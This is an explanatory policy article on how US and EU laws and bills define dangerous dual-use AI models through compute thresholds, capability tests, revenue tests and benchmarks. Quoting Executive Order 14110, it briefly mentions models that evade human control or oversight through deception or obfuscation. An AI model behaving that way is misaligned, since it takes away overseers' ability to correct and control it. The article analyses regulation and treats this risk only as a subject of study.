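# How laws define dangerous dual-use AI models: uplift tests, ease of modification and technical metrics

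## What a definition of a dangerous AI model has to do

An AI model is dual-use when the same abilities can serve both ordinary work and serious harm. A model that helps scientists develop medicines, for example, might also help terrorists develop toxins. Since 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have written rules for the few models where this danger seems greatest. US Executive Order 14110 (2023) called them *dual-use foundation models*, and the EU AI Act regulates *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. US state laws and federal bills mostly use *frontier model* for the most advanced general models. Executive Order 14409 (2026) created the category *covered frontier model* for models that pass a classified threshold of ability in cyber operations. These terms have different meanings, but each identifies models whose developers have extra duties, such as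 safety testing or reporting to a government.

A definition has to let developers determine whether it covers their model. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that a company unsure whether a rule applies may spend money on unnecessary compliance, or may break the law unintentionally and be penalized. Vague definitions also harm the public through weaker compliance, more expensive enforcement and lawsuits over the rule's scope. Executive Order 14409, for example, does not define its own key term and leaves the matter to a classified benchmarking process, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The White House finished the voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*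 in September. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* (2026) still listed the range of models covered among the unknowns.

A clear definition can still draw the line in the wrong place. If it covers too many models, developers of harmless ones must pay for testing and paperwork, and regulators have less time for the dangerous ones. If it covers too few, a dangerous model goes unregulated. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, as two drafts of California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, illustrate. The May 2024 draft covered models from very large training runs and any model likely to perform as well, so that it would include newer models trained more efficiently. The final draft replaced that addition with a minimum training cost, so that models would fall outside the law as training became cheaper.

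### The definition in Executive Order 14110

Section 3(k) of *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, sets out several conditions, all of which a model must meet to count as a dual-use foundation model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted this definition in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a draft guide for developers. Public comments on that draft include some of the closest readings of the definition.

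The first conditions are that the model is "trained on broad data" and "generally uses self-supervision", meaning it learns by predicting missing pieces of its training data, such as the next word of a text, without people labelling examples by hand. Developers build large language models this way. When the order appeared, the Center for a New American Security (2023), a Washington think tank, took the defined term to mean highly capable general-purpose models such as GPT-4.

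The model must also have at least "tens of billions of parameters", the numerical values that a model acquires in training and that determine its output. This is the only clause that comes close to giving a number, and it is a poor way to identify dangerous models. In their comments on *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models that met the training and size conditions, or about 120 without narrow models such as those trained only on biological sequences. They thought that few of these, if any, posed a serious risk. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which used the order's definition in its own report on models with downloadable parameters, also observed that AI researchers use the term "foundation model" without any minimum size.

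The model must also be "applicable across a wide range of contexts". Schuett and colleagues suggested that NIST state that image-only models fail this condition. They also said that biological design tools, which are specialised models for work with biological molecules, may have significant dual-use potential but fall outside the definition because they are too narrow. In the second draft of its guide, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), NIST acknowledged that people can also misuse many smaller, domain-specific models, but it left them out of scope. The size and breadth conditions therefore exclude some models for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous they are.

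The performance clause brings danger into the definition by covering a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The words about modification extend the definition to what somebody else could make the model do, for instance through fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a trained model's behaviour. They matter most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The order does not specify how much work counts as easy, and it puts no number on "high levels of performance". Schuett and colleagues expected some companies to respond to this ambiguity with too much caution. They still advised NIST to leave some of it in place, because nobody yet knew exactly which models posed serious risks. They suggested reducing it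 by listing kinds of models that the definition clearly includes or excludes.

The clause ends with three examples, and the phrase "such as" before them means that the list is open:

- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets;
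- allowing the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The word "performance" has to cover all three examples, though each calls for a different kind of measurement. The weapons example depends on how much the model lowers an existing barrier, so it requires a comparison between people who have the model and people who do not. Testers could examine the cyber example on the model alone, by giving it systems to attack. Evasion of control concerns the model's own behavior and could occur without a malicious user.

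The definition's final sentence covers a model even if its developer supplies it with safeguards, meaning measures such as refusal training and output filters that keep users from the model's dangerous abilities. The reason can be inferred from NIST's second draft, which describes safeguards as often underdeveloped and brittle, with few techniques for checking whether they would hold under real conditions. Under the NIST guide, a developer considers safeguards when estimating the risk that remains before a release, but having them doesn't exempt the developer from examining the model for dangerous abilities.

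### The order's revocation

This definition did not by itself determine which companies had to report to the government. The order directed the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and supplied an interim threshold based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The order therefore combined a description of the danger, in Section 3(k), with a figure that companies could check against their own records.

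President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, but NIST's online glossary still carries the full definition under *dual-use foundation model*, including the sentence on safeguards. The second draft of NIST's misuse guide also repeats the definition. NIST released that draft five days before the rescission and took comments on it until March 15, 2025. The voluntary guide sets out seven objectives for developers, from anticipating misuse before training to publishing how they manage it. It applies the definition to some harms that the order's three examples do not mention, such as the generation of child sexual abuse material.

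A bill since introduced in Congress, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026, uses a similar idea. According to Legisletter's summary of *H.R. 8094*, the bill would cover a company whose model performs at levels that could pose serious risks, or whose model exceeds a set threshold for monthly users, monthly downloads or training compute. It would also lower the minimum size to one billion parameters. The order covered only models that were both large and dangerous, whereas the bill would not require dangerous performance if a model met one of the other three triggers.

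### The objection to the label "dual-use"

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) objected to the whole category of dual-use models in its comments on NIST's first draft. ICLE argued that virtually any tool has both benign and harmful uses, so the label is nearly meaningless as a basis for targeted regulation, and that it creates an unwarranted presumption that the models are harmful. ICLE considered the example about evading human control especially loose and said that encryption would fit it. It wanted regulators to focus on specific, demonstrable harms in particular settings.

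This is a fair criticism of the word, but it has less force against the definition, which covers a model only if it performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes this as a capability threshold combined with a risk threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability at dangerous tasks above which a rule or safeguard applies. A model must also meet every other condition in the definition. Encryption software may well help people evade oversight, but it lacks the required broad training data and tens of billions of parameters, so the definition excludes it regardless of the clause that worried ICLE.

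A narrower objection still holds, because the definition depends almost entirely on the words "high", "serious" and "easily", and the order gives no measure for any of them. ICLE's preferred remedy has its own weakness for mass-casualty weapons, since a regulator who waits for demonstrated harm may not act until after an attack. ICLE's second choice was a test of marginal risk, the additional risk that a model introduces beyond what already exists. NIST moved in the same direction. Its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the notice that accompanied the second draft, lists a stronger emphasis on marginal risk among the main changes. Under that approach, help that a malicious person could get just as easily from existing tools does not count against the model.

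### Compute, capability and risk

Regulators in other industries often set limits on risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues write that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, so nobody can produce figures of that quality for an AI model.

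Lawmakers therefore use capability as a proxy for risk, because much of the danger comes from what a model can do. They use training compute as a proxy for capability, because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable.

Compute is only loosely related to capability, and capability to risk. The risk a capability creates depends on how many malicious people there are, what resources they have and how well society has prepared. NIST adds that serious harm usually requires a series of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them, while physical materials, equipment and distribution remain obstacles. Compute is an imprecise measure of capability because better algorithms can produce the same capability with less compute. NIST accepts that compute, data and parameter counts are useful rules of thumb in some cases, but finds their relationship to capability and misuse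 risk uncertain. A rule based on compute is therefore exposed to errors in estimating both capability and risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that definitions built from proxies for other proxies are particularly likely to drift away from their purpose. It cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people aim at it.

The criteria fall into three families, which measure at different points along this chain. Input criteria measure what went into a model, such as its parameters, its data and, above all, its training compute. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Benchmark criteria use the finished model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or questions. Uplift criteria measure at the point closest to the harm. Uplift is how much a model improves what people can do, so it always depends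 on a baseline, the resources those people are assumed to have without the model. They are often novices, people without specialist training in the task, whom legal texts call "non-experts". Experimenters can express uplift as a risk ratio, the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. If 10 percent of novices complete a task unaided and 15 percent complete it with a model, the risk ratio is 1.5.

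Ease of modification is a separate issue for all three families. A benchmark score or an uplift result describes the tested version of a model. A rule has to settle whether it covers only that version or also versions that others could produce from it by fine-tuning, and if so, how much effort the fine-tuning may take.

### Qualities of a good criterion

The Institute for Law & AI, in a commentary on compute thresholds, says a threshold should be clear, measurable and verifiable, and should correlate with the risk that the policy addresses. *Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, adds that regulators should be able to apply the metric early in a model's life. The legal literature also repeatedly raises concerns about gaming, cost and obsolescence. Together, these sources give six qualities for comparing criteria: a good criterion tracks risk, can be applied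 early, can be measured reliably, is hard to game, is cheap to apply and can be updated.

The requirements for a definition can conflict. Uplift tracks risk more closely than compute does, but developers can estimate compute before training starts, while they generally can't measure a model's capabilities until it exists. A definition based on capabilities can therefore govern a model's release but can hardly govern the decision to train it. Capabilities are also harder to measure reliably, because the result depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. NIST recommends that testers adjust prompts, add supporting software and fine-tune the model to maximize its performance, and that they allow for any gap between their own effort and what a determined attacker could invest. A developer who wants a low score has an incentive to do none of this, so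 it matters whether outsiders can check the result.

The cost of applying the test falls most heavily on developers of harmless models, since they too must apply it to learn that they are exempt. NIST's approach is to start with inexpensive automated tests and use more precise, expensive ones only where the first results are inconclusive or point to a risk.

The Institute for Law & AI calls updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, and the history of export controls supports that view. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many theoretical operations they could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. The unit itself eventually became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective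 at best. Changing a US regulation through the usual public consultation takes several months to several years, and changing a statute is generally harder.

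## Definitions that count training compute

Most lawmakers who define risky models by an input choose training compute. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the common first measure for deciding which models need closer oversight. The totals are so large that laws state them as powers of ten, such as 10²⁶, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

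Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, whereas a computer's speed is the number it performs per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that rate, a developer would need roughly 10,000 of these chips running for a year to reach 10²⁶ operations. In practice it would need more, because chips do not run at full speed throughout a training run.

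### Estimating a model's training compute

For a large language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute, C, measured in FLOP, is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training run. To predict the next token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. It then calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error so that it can adjust them all, which takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

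N includes only the parameters that are active for a given token. Many recent models contain sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. If such a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, training it takes about a tenth of the compute needed to train a model that uses all 1 trillion on the same data.

Three invented models show what the formula gives:

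- **400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens:** 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- **1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens:** 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
- **30 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens:** 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is a distilled model, meaning that its developer trained it to imitate a larger one.

There is no standard method for measuring training compute, which could cause disputes about models near a threshold. Heim and Koessler recommend guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but they do not think the exact method is critical. The compute in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two is off by about half a year of growth. That is close enough for a regulator who wants to cover roughly the right group of models, but the choice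 of method still matters to a company whose estimate falls on either side of a 10²⁶ threshold, at 9 × 10²⁵ under one method and 1.1 × 10²⁶ under another.

### The thresholds

Executive Order 14110 introduced a compute threshold in 2023, with an interim rule that required reports on any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". Most AI training uses floating-point arithmetic, but including integer operations prevented developers from escaping the rule by changing the number format.

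The order set a second threshold, a thousand times lower at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. By the formula above, a biological model with 10 billion parameters would cross it after about 1.7 trillion tokens. The lower threshold allowed for the possibility that a small specialised model could be dangerous in its own field. None of the later US laws and bills discussed here has a similar threshold. All of them except SB 1047 also cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general output, which excludes most biological models regardless of compute.

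The table shows how each rule would treat the three invented models.

| Rule | Status | Compute threshold | 400 billion parameters (3.6 × 10²⁵) | 1 trillion parameters (1.2 × 10²⁶) | 30 billion parameters, distilled (2.7 × 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, interim rule | Rescinded January 2025 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models | Outside | Covered | Outside |
| California SB 1047, final version | Vetoed September 2024 | 10²⁶, plus a cost above $100 million | Outside | Covered if training cost enough | Outside |
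| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵, rebuttable | Presumed covered | Presumed covered | Depends on how its training data is counted |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ | Outside | Covered | Outside |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 10²⁶ | Outside | Covered | Outside |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 10²⁶ | Outside | Covered | Outside |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced July 2026 | 10²⁶ | Outside | Covered | Outside |

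#### California's SB 1047

The final version of SB 1047 required both 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million at average cloud prices. The two requirements match when 10¹⁸ operations cost one dollar. Compute cost more than that when legislators wrote the bill, so any model that met the compute threshold also met the cost requirement. If the price fell to 25 cents, the cost requirement would raise the effective threshold to 4 × 10²⁶ operations without any change to the law. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that a state agency could have updated the compute threshold from 2027, but only a new statute could have changed the cost requirement.

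Governor Gavin Newsom objected to this approach in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not anyone had deployed it in a high-risk setting.

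#### The state laws at 10²⁶

Exactly a year after the veto, California enacted SB 53 with the same compute threshold. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It has no cost floor and no lower threshold for specialised models, so it does not address Newsom's objection about small models. But it requires less of developers than SB 1047, which would have made them put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm. SB 53 mainly requires them to publish safety plans and report incidents, so covering a harmless model by mistake burdens its developer less.

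New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts California's definition. The original act combined 10²⁶ operations with a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and it also covered distilled models. The amendment dropped the cost floor and the provision on distilled models. The governor signed the original act on December 19, 2025, and the amendment on March 27, 2026, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's online statute book gives January 1, 2027 as the amended act's effective date.

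Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* matches California's almost word for word, so a developer can use one compute estimate in all three states.

#### The EU's rebuttable presumption

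The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines by comparison with the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, explains in its commentary *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model could try this. Training that model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is well above the EU line but only about a third of the threshold in the American laws, and rivals may have trained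 much larger models since. The Commission can also designate a model below the EU line, using the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII.

The rebuttal reduces the number of outdated models under regulation, but it depends on how a model compares with others. A model that could help with a serious attack does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one. If the Commission accepted every rebuttal based on relative capability, dangerous models could leave the category because better ones had been released. The Commission could bring them back by designating them individually, but only if it recognised the danger.

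### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a federal definition at 10²⁶ operations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred it to two committees that day, and *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) shows no later action as of September. Even the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had not reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

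#### What counts toward the total

The bill adds the compute from the original training run to the compute from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful outputs. Developers use it, for example, to make models better at solving mathematical problems. SB 53 already had this counting rule, and New York and Illinois adopted it too.

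Heim and Koessler argued for counting only the compute used in pre-training, the main training run. They pointed out that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, and that developers may fine-tune the same model many times, so counting fine-tuning would require repeated measurements. They also thought leaving out fine-tuning would make little difference, since it usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was about 14 percent, apart from one small robotics model.

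At those rates, the rule affects only models that are already close to the threshold. A model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training would stay below 10²⁶ after adding 1 percent and cross it after adding 14 percent. But those figures date from 2024, and a developer could use far more compute for reinforcement learning. A model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training and 5 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning would total 1.1 × 10²⁶, and a rule that counted only pre-training would miss it. Counting all training compute is more work, but it removes an easy way to stay under the threshold by moving compute from one stage of training to another.

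The three state laws count "other material modifications", while the bill counts any "other substantial modification", which it defines elsewhere as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights. This wording is flawed because releasing weights uses no training compute. The definition also applies only to frontier models, and the count is supposed to establish whether a model is one.

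#### A threshold that can only rise

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act would allow an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to "increase" the compute threshold by regulation, but not lower it. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Trahan's office, also mentions only increases. The Under Secretary would review the threshold at least every two years, and a change could take effect no earlier than 180 days after publication.

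The Under Secretary would have to choose the threshold that best covers models and developers presenting catastrophic risk while leaving out the rest. The Under Secretary would have to consider factors including advances in algorithmic efficiency. These advances are largely a reason to lower the threshold, because a smaller training run could then produce a dangerous model, but the Under Secretary could not lower it in response.

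The restriction has some merit because a company planning a training run well below 10²⁶ could be confident that no agency would extend the law to cover it, and Congress would keep control over which new companies it regulates. But the bill would also limit what states could do about smaller models. According to the sponsors' summary, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting at the frontier, and it is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still regulate how people use AI. But if models at 10²⁵ turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass another act to bring their developers under this law.

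Other laws allow for the threshold to be raised or lowered. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result.

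### Why regulators use compute

California's instructions to its Department of Technology closely match the advantages that Heim and Koessler claim for compute. A developer chooses the size of the model and the amount of data before training starts, so it can estimate the total compute in advance. SB 53 relies on this when it treats a company as a frontier developer once it has begun training a model with the intention of using more than 10²⁶ operations. The status applies before the model is finished, and the company cannot postpone it by delaying tests.

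Compute is also easy to calculate, and outsiders can partly check it. Companies that rent out computing power know how much a customer has used and can confirm a developer's figure without learning the model's design. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold mainly affects companies that can afford to comply.

The claim that compute tracks risk rests on scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between training compute and a model's error in predicting data. More compute generally means less error, and models with less error tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more damage if misused. People also use and rely on them more widely, so their failures have larger consequences.

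The same relationship makes a compute threshold hard to game. A developer that gets under it by training with fewer operations, but with the same methods, will usually get a weaker model and probably a less dangerous one, so avoiding the rule also reduces the risk it was meant to address. But a developer that finds better methods, or copies the abilities of an existing model, can use less compute without giving up much performance.

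Training compute is only an indirect measure of risk, so Heim and Koessler recommend using it as an initial filter to bring models to a regulator's attention. They would use later tests to determine which safety measures a developer must adopt.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Improvements in algorithms weaken the link between training compute and ability. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a developer needs only 10²⁶ ÷ *g*ᵗ operations to match what 10²⁶ operations achieved at the start.

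The result is sensitive to *g*. If the requirement had halved every year after October 2023, when Executive Order 14110 set its threshold, a developer would need about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in October 2026, far below the American thresholds but still above the European one. If the requirement had fallen by two-thirds each year, the figure would be 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is also below the EU threshold and not far above the distilled model's 2.7 × 10²⁴. These rates are illustrative assumptions, but they show that the difference between twofold and threefold annual progress can determine within three years whether even the lower threshold still covers such a model.

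Improvements after the main training run have a similar effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can improve a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the bottom of that range, the 400-billion-parameter model would perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. If the improvement took little compute, the model's official count would hardly change, and the model would still not meet any American threshold in the table.

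The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows over time. No model on the market had passed 10²⁶ operations when the executive order appeared. The Center for Data Innovation, citing figures from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the first to do so was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which means the number would nearly double every year. The Center objects that lawmakers wanted to regulate a handful of exceptional systems but will end up regulating a couple of hundred.

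The compute used in the largest training runs has also been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, it grows from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ in roughly 20 months, so the EU's lower threshold covers the largest models less than two years earlier than a 10²⁶ threshold would. Two years after the leading developers pass 10²⁶, their largest runs would use 16 times that much compute. A model just over the 10²⁶ threshold would then be far behind the frontier but would still legally count as a frontier model.

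These trends call for opposite corrections. A legislature that wants to regulate only the most advanced models should raise the threshold as training runs grow, while one that wants to regulate every model above a certain level of danger should lower it as methods improve. Heim and Koessler say that the right direction is not obvious. Besides algorithmic efficiency, they consider whether experience shows the covered models to be harmless, whether small companies are starting to cross the threshold, and how well society can cope with attacks. An agency could reasonably raise the threshold after finding that models just above it pose little risk, but it would have much less reason to do so just because there were more of them.

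The Center for Data Innovation would rather have Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. That would address the drift more directly, but developers could no longer tell before training whether the law covered them.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer get around a compute threshold much faster than general progress in algorithms would. The developer uses a large model, the teacher, to produce examples or other training signals for a smaller model, the student. The student can inherit much of the teacher's behaviour with a fraction of the training compute. In the third worked case, training the student took 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If its teacher was the 1-trillion-parameter model, that is about 1/44 of the compute used to train the teacher.

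Laws differ on whether a teacher model's compute counts toward the total for a student distilled from it. The American texts count the original training run and later modifications to "a preceding foundation model". That wording probably covers a compressed copy of a frontier model, because a developer makes one by changing the trained model, for example by removing some of its parameters or storing them with less precision. A distilled student usually has its own parameters and training run, and the teacher remains unchanged, so on the most natural reading the student's count starts from zero. New York's first version of the RAISE Act explicitly addressed this gap, but the March 2026 amendment reopened it.

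The EU's approach could produce a different result. Recital 111 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage that accompanies the binding articles, counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning data that a model produces. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, since the model only has to run forward. If the 1-trillion-parameter teacher wrote all 15 trillion tokens of the student's training data, that would take 2 × 10¹² × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Adding the student's own training gives about 3.3 × 10²⁵, more than three times the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Even if the teacher wrote only a quarter of the data, the total would slightly exceed the threshold.

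This method covers many distilled models that the American laws would miss, but it does not measure what the student learned. A small set of carefully chosen examples might transfer a dangerous ability while adding little to the total, whereas trillions of tokens of harmless text would add a great deal. The total is also harder to verify when the student's developer does not own the teacher. Heim and Koessler consider it impractical to count even fine-tuning, and counting synthetic data would give regulators another set of records to check.

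### Compute used when a model answers

Training thresholds also don't count the compute that a model uses when it answers. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and they can often solve harder problems by working for longer. By the same estimate of two operations per parameter, the 400-billion-parameter model uses about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens. Writing 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes 100 times as many operations, but the model's training count is still 3.6 × 10²⁵.

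Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ considerably in what they can do, depending on how long users run them. The Center for Data Innovation observes that a smaller model that reasons for longer may match a larger one that answers immediately, yet the law may cover only the larger one.

Adding this compute to the total would create other problems. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as generating text, so the 400-billion-parameter model's count would double once it had generated 45 trillion tokens for its users, three times as many as it was trained on. A popular but harmless chatbot could cross a threshold because many people used it, and its developer could not know the final count before release. A limit on the compute used for each answer would be closer to what matters, but the person running an open-weight model can change that amount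 at will. Training compute is at least fixed once a version of a model is finished.

### Size, revenue and spending

Parameter counts work best as a supplement to compute because they are easy to check but leave out the amount of training data. The 30-billion-parameter model meets the old executive order's requirement of "tens of billions of parameters", although its training compute is far below every general threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says training compute is the input most closely correlated with performance, but notes that partly redundant measures can still be useful as a backup.

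SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 also use revenue to decide which companies face stricter rules. Each law applies these rules to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a frontier model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish and follow a detailed safety framework. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model and reporting critical safety incidents. New York used to define large developers by compute but switched to revenue with the 2026 amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

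A revenue test protects small companies from costs they may not be able to afford, but it can miss a well-funded laboratory that sells very little. The FRONTIER Act tries to address this by also counting spending and by measuring over three years. A large developer would be one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development during that period. The figures for a very large developer are $5 billion and $10 billion, and it would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety practices.

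A laboratory that had trained a frontier model, spent $2 billion over three years and earned $60 million would be a large developer under the federal bill, but it would fall below the states' revenue threshold. If it earned only $40 million, it would not be a large developer under the federal bill either, because the bill sets minimums for both spending and revenue. None of these tests would cover a rich company whose models were all trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In the findings of SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need further legislation.

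## Definitions that use benchmark scores

Testers run a benchmark on the finished model, so the score reflects gains from better algorithms and distillation, which a measure of training compute leaves out. A score has no legal effect until a rule specifies which benchmark to use, how hard testers must try to get a high score, and what result changes a model's legal status.

### From test questions to a legal status

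There are five steps from a benchmark to a legal status:

1. Somebody chooses the tasks.
2. Testers elicit the model's best performance.
3. They score the results.
4. They compare the score with a reference, such as the average of human experts or the result of an earlier model.
5. Somebody sets a cut-off, and models above it get the legal status.

Different people usually make the choices behind a definition based on benchmark scores. The researchers who build the benchmark choose the tasks and the scoring rule, and often also collect the human reference scores. Whoever runs the test, frequently the model's own developer, decides how much effort to put into eliciting the model's capabilities. Only the cut-off is clearly a legislator's or regulator's choice, and its meaning depends on all the others.

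*Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in a hazardous field, with 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many of them with images. The questions are meant to test knowledge that specialists gain from experience and seldom write down. Each question comes with a list of statements, and the respondent gets credit only for selecting all the correct ones and no others. Five statements allow 32 different selections, so a random guess would be right about 3 percent of the time.

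Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, the leading model in the 2025 study, scored 43.8 percent. Because each expert answered a different selection of questions, the researchers compared o3 with each expert on that expert's selection, and o3 outscored 94 percent of them. Later models scored higher, including Grok 4.1 at about 60 percent, according to xAI's model card from November 2025.

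A regulator would still have to choose a cut-off, such as the experts' average, the best expert's score or a round number, and o3's status might depend on the choice. Sampling error also matters when a score is close to the cut-off. If the 322 questions are a random sample of those the researchers could have asked, the standard error of a score *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/322). For o3 this is about 2.8 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent range of roughly 38 to 49 percent. A cut-off of 45 percent falls inside that range, so a different set of equally good questions might put o3 on the other side of it.

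Cyber benchmarks can test actions more directly, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. In the paper's first tests, the best combination of model and supporting software succeeded about 12 percent of the time. Anthropic reported 83 percent for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. CyberGym has no expert baseline like the virology test's, so a regulator would have to test human professionals before setting the cut-off at their level.

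### SB 1047's equivalence clause

The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 used benchmarks to keep its compute threshold from going out of date. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, performance was to be measured by benchmarks commonly used to assess the general performance of leading models.

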